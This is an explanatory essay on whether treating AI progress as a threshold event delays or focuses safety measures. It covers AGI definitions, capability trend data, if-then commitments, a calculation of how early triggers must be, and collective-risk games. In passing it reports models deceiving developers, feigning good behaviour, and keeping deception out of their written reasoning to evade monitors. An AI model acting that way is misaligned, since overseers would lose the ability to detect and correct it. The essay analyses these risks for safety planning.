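# How treating AI progress as a threshold event affects when safety measures are adopted

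## Threshold and continuous views of AI progress

People who plan for advanced AI disagree about how it will progress, and this affects when they think safety measures should begin. In the threshold view, progress leads to a point that changes what people must do once it is crossed, usually the arrival of a named kind of system, such as the first machine that can do most of what a person can. In the continuous view, progress is a series of steps, none of them decisive. Planners who hold the threshold view tend to ask how far away the point is, while those who hold the continuous view ask what they can learn from the current system about the next one.

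OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has held both views. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it wrote that it used to see the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, as a "discontinuous moment". It had expected its systems to go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects the first AGI to be "just one point" in a series of steadily more useful systems.

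OpenAI drew opposite safety lessons from the threshold and continuous views of AI progress. If progress jumps, today's systems offer little direct experience of the one that matters, so developers can only practise for it by handling weak systems with more caution than their power seems to deserve. OpenAI gave its initial refusal to release the language model GPT-2 as an example. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by releasing the current one, watching how people use and misuse it, and applying what they learn. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. OpenAI recalled that when ChatGPT launched, people in the field who expected a jump saw the launch as a setback, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

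OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in the theory that releasing them improves safety. Its history is also evidence against a simple link between threshold thinking and delay. By its own account, the company was cautious early, with a weak model, because it expected a jump in AI capabilities. Such a belief delays safety work only when people treat the time before the threshold as time they can spend on something else.

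### Definitions of AGI and what lies beyond it

AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can change its expected arrival date by decades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plans on a demanding standard of individual skill. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses an economic test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford used a looser standard in a 2023 essay, which Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

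| Source | What counts as AGI | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Matching or exceeding the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Plausibly by 2030 |
| Sarma and colleagues | Performing most economically valuable work at or above human level, across many domains | Central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and computing trends, for this and similar definitions |
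| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in Musser | Handling an open-ended range of tasks, including ones outside the system's direct training | Already here in 2023 |

Sarma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Both dates are late compared with more recent forecasts, but the 69-year gap is still instructive because the two questions sound so similar. Rewording a question without changing its definition could shift the answer by a further ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also found that people in the same organisation reached very different conclusions from the same data, even when they used the same terms, so definitions do not explain all of the disagreement.

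When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser found that veterans of the field were not convinced that calling a system AGI settles much. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn more from far less text. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, called the human level "an arbitrary point" and always expected machines to pass it.

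Superintelligence lies beyond that point and refers to AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to Agüera y Arcas, many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, but he would distinguish generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to much more capable AI, and it may be sudden or gradual.

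The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second link is the doubtful one because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and extra labour may not make up for a shortage of it. Davidson thought recent evidence that labour had roughly doubled the speed of research ruled out the strongest version of this objection, but he still considered an explosive takeoff "far from inevitable".

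### A jump, an arrival and a trigger

The word "threshold" has three meanings in these debates. It can mean a jump in progress, where ability leaps above its earlier trend. It can mean an arrival event, a milestone such as AGI that people speak of as happening at a particular time. Or it can mean a trigger, a point agreed in advance at which a stated duty begins.

A single curve is enough to tell them apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. On its original chart that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that models start out able to finish one-hour tasks. After t months they can finish tasks of length

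H(t) = 2^(t/4) hours.

Suppose a company promises extra monitoring once its models can finish 32-hour tasks. The curve reaches 32 hours at month 20. The figure is about 27 hours a month earlier and about 38 hours a month later, with growth of 19% a month both before and after the threshold. The technology does not change abruptly at month 20, and the duty begins then only because people chose 32 hours. If they had chosen 16, it would have begun four months sooner.

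If the model released in month 20 could finish 512-hour tasks, that would be a jump, because it would deliver sixteen months of expected progress at once. The date of an arrival event, by contrast, depends on how people define AGI. Two people who agree about every point on the curve can date AGI two years apart if one applies the term to a system that can finish 32-hour tasks, which arrives in month 20, and the other holds out for 2,048-hour projects, about a working year, which arrive in month 44.

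One current proposal for a trigger of this kind uses pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss figures, which companies normally keep secret, and argued that loss could inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would adopt "common limits" based partly on loss. It would not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. The plan does not depend on a sudden jump at the limit.

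Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a cap on pretraining would therefore encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning.

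### Smooth capability and abrupt effects

Continuous progress can still feel abrupt to the people living through it. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay written for an online forum on AI safety, distinguishes a true step, where a quantity has no values in between, from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. On a slope, there will be intermediate models that have begun to deceive their developers but do it badly, and a developer who keeps testing for deception can catch one, study it and pause. With a true step, no such models come before the first one that deceives competently.

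Readers of the essay doubted that the distinction matters in practice. One imagined an algorithm that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours of training. Its progress would be continuous, but nobody would have time to use the intermediate stages. The essay's author replied that developers control the training and can halt it, provided their oversight runs fast enough. Another reader said that continuous and threshold progress become equivalent when the change happens faster than people can observe it, decide and act. That seems right, and it makes the duration of the curve's steep part, relative to the time a response takes, more important than whether the curve has a gap.

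A technology's effects can also be abrupt if people wait to adopt it until it is good enough in every respect. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Regulators may keep them off the road until they are safe in all circumstances, and by then they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly when such cars become common, even though the software improved gradually. AI Impacts thought this effect was limited because new technology usually starts by assisting people rather than replacing them all at once.

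Mathematics may be a recent case of an ability appearing at a threshold. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. Nothing in the loss figures marks 0.76 as special. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.68 and 0.70, though that summary does not name them. A trigger for safety measures based on loss would therefore be easy to measure but would give little warning of what a model could do once it reached that level.

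### Whether progress jumps

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. It counted an advance as a discontinuity if it pushed a measure well above its past trend, and sized the jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Computer chess, for example, gained a little over five years of progress at once in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years were rare on measures people cared about, with about five verified examples and several others that were likely. The count excludes trivial jumps from zero to one when something is first invented.

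AI Impacts then considered reasons AGI might be an exception. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes after a short period of evolution, which suggests that a little more intelligence can produce much larger results. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, and that shared culture may explain more of the lead than individual brains do. Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple, undiscovered algorithm, but people have discovered many simple things without producing large jumps. The ease of copying software does not make AGI special either, because each new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that is already on every machine. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing and called the question open. It added that recursive self-improvement would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be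 only a little faster than the one before, though it could look much like one from outside.

Google DeepMind's plans rest on a more careful version of the same expectation. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not leap while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. They do not assume that progress will be gradual over time. If AI automates research, the inputs themselves could grow very quickly, leaving little time to notice and react. Their assumption lets them test safety methods on present models and plan for the next several increases in scale, deferring anything more powerful. Planners who expect continuous progress can still use thresholds. Shah and colleagues define levels of ability at which misuse could cause severe harm, tie each level to a test score, and propose to prepare safeguards according to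 forecasts of when models will reach it.

Pretraining loss data from 2026 are somewhat hard to reconcile with either view. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Their fitted line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

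By AI Impacts' measure, nine months of progress at the new rate equals a little over five years at the old one. That is about the size of the chess jump, but it is spread over several models, so the plot shows a bend instead of a step. The measure gives odd results when the earlier trend is very flat or very steep. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and against a nearly flat trend any ordinary gain counts as many years of progress. On METR's steep task-length curve, by contrast, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, so a model would have to handle tasks about a billion times as long as its predecessor could to count as a ten-year jump.

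The cause of the bend is also disputed. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the inputs built up gradually and were only applied suddenly, and Google DeepMind's assumption would still hold. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the bend is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

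Techkoll reports no matching break through early 2026 in two broader measures of ability, METR's own index and one from the research group Epoch AI. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer written reasoning, which loss does not measure. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability.

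Those broader measures also bend, but at other dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up to the arrival of models trained to reason at length, but one of its four measures fits a single straight line. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and thought AI probably drove much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace had doubled once, in 2024, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have had the same one-time speed-up a year later.

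Together, the figures fit continuous progress with changes of pace better than a single leap. But a change of pace can still catch a safety team unprepared if analysts identify it only months afterwards.

### Delay, dispute and focus

These distinctions lead to three testable hypotheses about how a threshold framing affects when safety measures are adopted.

The delay hypothesis is that people who expect a decisive threshold put off safeguards until it looks close or someone announces it. Safeguards that take a long time to build would then arrive late. Evidence for the hypothesis would be cases where warning signs and the means to act were available, but those responsible still waited for the threshold.

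Disputes over what counts as crossing a threshold may also delay safety measures. Under the dispute hypothesis, attaching consequences to a term such as AGI gives everyone affected a reason to contest its meaning, especially as the consequences draw near. Two patterns would support this hypothesis: definitions that shift shortly before a duty would begin, and decisions that stall while experts argue over whether a system qualifies.

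The focus hypothesis holds the opposite, that a stated threshold gives people something to prepare for and makes inaction visible when a model crosses it. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects unaided or automating more than half of AI research. If they are right, safeguards should more often be ready by the time a model reaches a capability when someone has set a threshold for it.

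More than one of these claims could be true, because they may concern different kinds of threshold. An arrival event that nobody can measure seems most likely to cause disputes, while a trigger with a test attached seems most likely to focus effort. Either could cause delay if people treat the threshold as the date to start safety work rather than the deadline for finishing it.

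## Arguments that thresholds delay, confuse or focus safety work

People argued for each of these hypotheses years before anyone had records of how companies behave at a threshold. They disagree about a few premises, including how fast capability grows, how long a test takes, and how long people will argue over the result. A planner with rough numbers for these three can work out how early a trigger has to be.

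### A milestone nobody can act on

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attacked the idea of planning around AGI in a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had just released its o3 model, and some prominent commentators thought it was already AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the question hardly mattered. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A milestone is worth planning around only if people can tell when they have reached it and if reaching it soon changes the world.
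2. Nobody will be able to tell when a system becomes AGI.
3. A system that did count as AGI would have no immediate effect on the world.
4. So when a company announces AGI, businesses, governments and safety teams have no reason to do anything different.

The first premise comes from a contrast with nuclear weapons. The builders of the atomic bomb knew they had succeeded because it exploded. The bomb also helped end a war quickly and changed world politics permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI will have neither of these properties, although people imagine it with both.

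Narayanan and Kapoor defend the second premise by examining the available definitions of AGI. Some define it by its effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Those effects depend on the state of the world as much as on the machine, so no laboratory test could establish them in advance. For example, no matter how capable an AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. Other definitions concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands, which researchers have never found a good way to observe. The most common definitions rely on test scores, but developers can train a system to do well on a test without making it useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect, once they know what it has done.

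The third premise rests on how slowly technology spreads. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor address catastrophic risk separately by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. They point out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two when he defines "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and giving people directions are powers that somebody has to grant. If people decide how much power to grant, no level of capability marks the point where they lose control.

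That last step requires people to keep withholding power when granting it would be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong incentives, backed by regulation, to keep AI under adequate oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), instead expects competition to lead firms to remove human reviewers once they no longer improve the result.

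Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AGI would cause mass unemployment overnight. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss the risk of misuse, because one person with a dangerous assistant can do harm whether or not the rest of the economy has adopted it.

The best reply concerns recursive self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. It argues that the resulting models would be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because research has other bottlenecks, such as computing costs and data that come only from interacting with the real world. But they concede that they could be wrong and that such a loop could have some sudden effects, so they consider early-warning systems for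 it important. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture it, because a system could qualify as AGI while self-improvement was still far off, or the loop could begin in a system that did not qualify.

This concession limits their conclusion to AGI as an arrival event and leaves room for a trigger based on a particular capability, such as automating AI research. It matters more now than in 2025 because the evidence Davidson discusses has weakened the objection about computing power.

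*The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the word has become less useful as AI has improved. In the early 2000s, when an AI system could read postcodes or catch card fraud but not both, "AGI" usefully referred to something much more general. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which is easy to point at from a distance but has no clear edge close up. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. Their abilities improved unevenly; if they had improved evenly, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Serious people said that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

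This is a serious problem for anyone who attaches a safety duty to AGI, because people could easily agree on the duty while AGI was remote, then find it hardest to apply when it fell due. Toner recommends naming the specific development that is supposed to change things and explaining why it would. One of her examples is the full automation of AI research, which could lead to an explosion in capability. Another is AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and so could do without people. These are clearer than AGI, although "full automation" may also become unclear when AI does nearly all of the research but people still do some. Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful because it is far enough off, though one of her readers thought people had already begun to muddle that term too.

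About 80 people from government, industry and research reached similar conclusions at a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants thought the risks would emerge as systems gained reasoning ability and autonomy, and would not depend on a single milestone. The organisation suggested that governments watch for particular capabilities, such as working alone for long periods. Participants also favoured "no-regrets" steps, which are worth taking whatever the timeline, such as building up the government's own ability to test models. These steps do not depend on a threshold, so nobody can delay them by disputing whether AI has crossed one. But they also have no deadline, so officials can easily put them behind more urgent work.

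### Safeguards that stop working between models

Mowshowitz agrees that no clean line separates AGI from what comes before it. But he disagrees with OpenAI's conclusion that continuous progress lets developers make each system safe by learning from the last one.

Mowshowitz's first premise is that developers design safeguards for the models they have. A later model may defeat those safeguards or pose threats they don't address, even if its general ability has risen only a little. For instance, a developer might detect deception by reading a model's written reasoning, but this works only until a model learns to keep the deception out of that reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks it quite likely that safeguards will fail just when failure becomes most dangerous, because greater capability can both defeat the safeguards and increase the harm if they fail.

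The second premise is that capability is growing exponentially. He concludes that people who refuse to respond until they can see the effects will respond too late. Suppose harm first becomes visible today, capability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes six months to build. By the time the safeguard is ready, the newest models will be about 2.8 times as capable as the ones that caused the harm.

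Mowshowitz also defends OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, arguing that the worries about it look silly only in hindsight. He recalls that people were demanding the immediate open release of the full model when nobody knew what effect it would have. The effect turned out to be negligible, but holding back let OpenAI find that out while it could still withdraw the model, which would have been impossible after an open release.

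The obvious counterargument is OpenAI's case for learning from release, and Mowshowitz accepts much of it. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, as long as developers use it partly to work out when to stop. That condition still requires a trigger, because developers who intend to stop at some point need to know what would make them stop.

A harder objection is that his second premise doesn't specify when to act. On an exponential curve, people can say at any time that waiting for visible harm means acting late. Someone who had acted on that reasoning at every release since GPT-2 would have held back several models that did little damage. His first premise can also be answered, because if progress is as continuous as Shah and colleagues assume, testers who retest a safeguard on each new model should see it weaken before it fails. Mowshowitz is less confident of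 getting that warning. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as releases that felt like breaks with what came before, though he offers this as an impression, without measurements.

### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people who wait for a clear sign of danger will wait too long. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If each member of a group had been as likely to respond as a student alone, the chance of nobody responding would have been less than 2% (0.25³).

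Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, yet people leave the building when they hear one. He explains this by common knowledge: everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He then applies the idea to AGI:

1. Most people will act on a shared danger only once a signal has made it socially acceptable.
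2. Every sign that AGI is near will be open to argument.
3. So no signal will make action socially acceptable before AGI actually exists.
4. So people who postpone safety work until such a signal will start too late to help much.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise mainly by arguing that whenever a computer does something that seemed to require general intelligence, either AI has advanced or the task was easier than people thought. He believes Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. The people closest to a breakthrough can also misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

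Yudkowsky also asked a conference panel that had called AGI distant to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One predicted that programs would not reach 80–90% on a test of language understanding, on which the best then scored 50–60%. Within months, researchers had a method that scored up to 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but came much closer to doing so.

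Yudkowsky argues that even an undeniable warning might not help, because institutions that have handled earlier warnings badly will probably handle the next one badly too. He saw a smaller version of this as a fundraiser, when people who planned to donate "next year" often gave the same answer a year later. He suggested that anyone who intends to work on AGI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can and then publish it.

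In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts agrees that an alarm for AGI may never come but disputes the first premise, having found that even real fire alarms often fail to get people to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 department store fire, all of them in the restaurant, where diners had been unusually reluctant to leave and some had wanted to finish their meals.

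Grace thinks people usually become cautious gradually. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people speak up early and accept the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. By her account, there was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole, COVID-19 or nuclear weapons. One reader replied that COVID-19 and climate change were good examples of people failing to coordinate before the damage was done. They interpret the same cases differently because Grace is considering whether people became cautious at all, and the reader whether they did so in time.

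Events since 2017 support part of each view. The conflicting announcements Toner lists suggest that signs of AGI have stayed as arguable as Yudkowsky predicted. But companies have taken some safety measures without agreeing that AGI is near. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reports that by September 2024, three leading developers had published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities and sixteen companies had announced plans to do so. This is evidence against the claim that people will do nothing until an alarm sounds. Whether they are acting fast enough depends on rates that neither Yudkowsky nor Grace estimates.

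One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people respond to alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, even a somewhat arbitrary signal could work, as long as people had agreed beforehand how to respond to it.

### Agreeing on a condition instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper, proposed something close to this, called an if-then commitment. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

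Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will appear, or whether they ever will, can still agree on what a developer should do if one does. People who expect such a capability soon think a commitment to take those steps will bring important protections soon. Those who think the capability is remote expect the commitment to require little more than testing. Both groups therefore have a reason to accept the commitment now, without first settling their disagreement.

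His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. The condition is met if a model's advice could give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer would then have to ensure that even determined users could not obtain such advice and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that could not meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it.

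Karnofsky expected such commitments to help with timing in two ways. First, a company that forecasts when the capability will arrive can work backwards from that date and hire enough people to have the safeguards ready. Second, it can build in a buffer by acting on the results of easier tasks, which evaluators use because nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices try to make a real weapon. Success on the easier tasks suggests that the capability is near, so a developer can start the safeguards before the capability has clearly arrived.

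He acknowledged several weaknesses. Testers may underestimate a model's capabilities if they prompt it badly or give it too few tools. Advance commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, and nobody can write a condition for a danger they have not thought of. He also did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run.

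Companies can take back such promises. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic abandoned many of its earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. The company cited competition, and Karnofsky, who worked there by then, had argued for the change.

People can also move a threshold before anyone has committed to it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, describes conditions that someone might have set in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI seemed to deceive people or feign good behaviour. Models have since done such things, and the post argues that companies should therefore pause. Holding companies to promises they never made is a little unfair, but the exercise is a useful way to check whether today's conditions are stricter than earlier ones or just apply at a later stage of AI progress.

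Karnofsky (2026) has since raised a deeper objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to protect people and late enough to persuade governments to act. He found a "grey zone" in between, where a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet make a compelling case that it is high.

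Anthropic (2026) gave biological weapons as its example when it announced the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic had introduced the relevant safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the safeguards were necessary, despite supporting a large randomised trial.

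So people who agree on a condition can still disagree about timing, because they may disagree about whether a model meets it. That dispute is at least narrower, and a developer can resolve it for its own models by treating doubt as a reason to act. Persuading others is harder. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it win over other companies and governments, but found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. Even so, Karnofsky believes the policy led Anthropic to build some protections it would otherwise have neglected, as the focus hypothesis predicts.

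### How early a trigger has to be

A short calculation puts several of these arguments on the same scale. Let D be the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous without safeguards, and let A be the level that triggers work on them. The other quantities are in months:

- d is how long capability takes to double
- T is the interval between tests
- r is how long the test results take
- L is the lead time, or how long the safeguards take to build

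If capability starts at A and doubles every d months, it is A × 2^(t/d) after t months. It reaches D when 2^(t/d) equals D/A, so the time available is d × log2(D/A) months.

For the time required, take the unluckiest case, in which capability passes A just after a test. The developer does not test again for T months, waits r months for the results and then spends L months building the safeguards. The trigger is early enough only if

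d × log2(D/A) ≥ T + r + L,

which is the same as

A/D ≤ 2^(−(T + r + L)/d).

In the earlier example of task lengths, capability doubles every four months. If tests run every three months, results take one month and safeguards take six, the developer needs ten months, during which capability doubles two and a half times. The trigger, A, can then be at most 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, of the dangerous level, D. If models became dangerous when they could complete 32-hour tasks, the trigger would have to be at tasks of about 5.7 hours. On the curve used earlier, models would reach that length in month 10 and the dangerous level in month 20.

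The highest workable trigger changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change from the example above | Months required | Highest trigger, as a share of D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18% |
| Capability doubles every eight months | 10 | 42% |
| Capability doubles every two months | 10 | 3% |
| Safeguards are ready in advance | 4 | 50% |
| Tests run every six months | 13 | 10.5% |
| People dispute the result for three months | 13 | 10.5% |
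| Tests show half the true capability | 14 | 9% |
| Tests show half, and people dispute the result | 17 | 5% |
| Results take nine months | 18 | 4% |

If tests show only half of a model's capability, they register A when the model is really at 2A. Capability doubles every four months in this example, so the developer learns four months late that the model has reached A. The weak testing that Karnofsky worries about therefore causes a slightly longer delay here than a three-month argument over the result.

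The six-month testing interval is realistic, since Anthropic plans to publish risk reports every three to six months. The nine-month wait is also realistic, given how long Anthropic's biological studies have gone without a clear answer. A company that waited for a clear answer before acting would need to set its trigger at about one twenty-fifth of the dangerous level. If it acted despite uncertainty, as Anthropic did, it could leave the nine-month wait out of this calculation.

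The calculation also gives an estimate of the delay that the delay hypothesis predicts. People who treat the dangerous level as the time to start work are setting A equal to D. In the example, they would go without safeguards for seven months if a test fell on the day models reached that level, and for up to ten months otherwise. After ten months, the newest models would be 5.7 times as capable as the first dangerous one.

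Yudkowsky's argument corresponds to the case where people never agree that a model has crossed the threshold. Safety measures that depend on their agreement would then never be adopted, however low they set the threshold. They would have to adopt the measures immediately, as Yudkowsky recommends, or agree beforehand on who decides whether a model has crossed it.

At a four-month doubling time, each month cut from any of the three delays allows a trigger about 19% higher. Lead time is the longest delay in the example, so shortening it can raise the trigger the most. If the safeguards are ready in advance, the developer needs only the four months for testing and results, and the trigger can rise from 18% of the dangerous level to 50%. This is a good argument for the no-regrets work that the roundtable participants wanted.

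A trigger can also become too late if progress speeds up after people agree on it. Suppose a company sets the trigger at 18% of D and progress then doubles in speed. The ten months between trigger and danger shrink to five, so safeguards that take ten months to prepare may arrive five months late. This is a real possibility, given that analysts found the changes of pace in the 2026 data only after they had happened.

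### The cost of acting early, and what the calculation omits

Triggering safeguards early also has drawbacks, because they take up staff time, slow down products and block some legitimate users. Karnofsky worries that requirements which seem unreasonable could divert safety-minded staff from more important work, tempt people to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose, and turn colleagues and the public against safety measures in general.

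Misjudging the doubling time can make safeguards arrive too early or too late. Suppose planners expect capability to double every four months and set the trigger at 18% of D, but it actually doubles every eight. Models then take twenty months to go from the trigger to the dangerous level. The safeguards are ready after seven to ten months, so the company pays for them ten to thirteen months too soon. If planners instead expect eight months and the doubling time is four, they set the trigger at 42% and have only five months, so the safeguards arrive two to five months late.

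A standard result from inventory planning gives the best balance between adopting safeguards too early and too late. If each month of unneeded safeguards causes a loss c and each month without needed ones causes a loss h, the expected loss is lowest when the probability of being late is c/(c + h). Someone who thinks a month without needed safeguards is nine times as bad as a month of unneeded ones should accept a 10% chance of being late. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should accept only 1%, and will want a lower trigger. This is a difficulty for Karnofsky's compromise, because people who agree on every forecast may still disagree about where to put the line if they disagree about how bad the harm would be.

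The calculation also assumes that capability is a single number that rises smoothly towards a known dangerous level. In practice, models are much better at some tasks than others, and nobody knows D in advance. If the true value is half the estimate, the company has four months less than it thought. Developers also release models in steps. With the trigger at 18% of D, a new model more than 5.7 times as capable as the last one tested could pass the trigger and the dangerous level together, without warning. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that safeguards lose effectiveness. If Mowshowitz is right that they do, the developer may need the lead time again for each major model.

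Finally, it assumes that a developer keeps going while it builds the safeguards. Under Karnofsky's original proposal, a developer that was not ready would hold the model back or pause its development. For that developer's own models, up to ten months of danger would become up to ten months of delay. Competitors could carry on, and the longer the delay, the more the developer would gain by deciding that its model had not crossed the threshold.

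## Experiments on danger points and on how they are described

A developer that pauses at a threshold achieves little if its competitors carry on. Economists have studied this problem in laboratory games, where everyone in a group loses money unless the members jointly pay enough to stay clear of a danger point. In message experiments, other researchers tell people that a danger is gradual or abrupt, near or distant, and then ask how worried they are and which policies they support. Most experiments of both kinds come from research on climate change, and only a few of the message experiments concern AI.

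### A loss that only the group can prevent

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues devised the basic game in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They could not talk to each other. If the account held less than €120 at the end, the players risked losing everything they had kept. When the risk was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% only one did, and at 10% none did.

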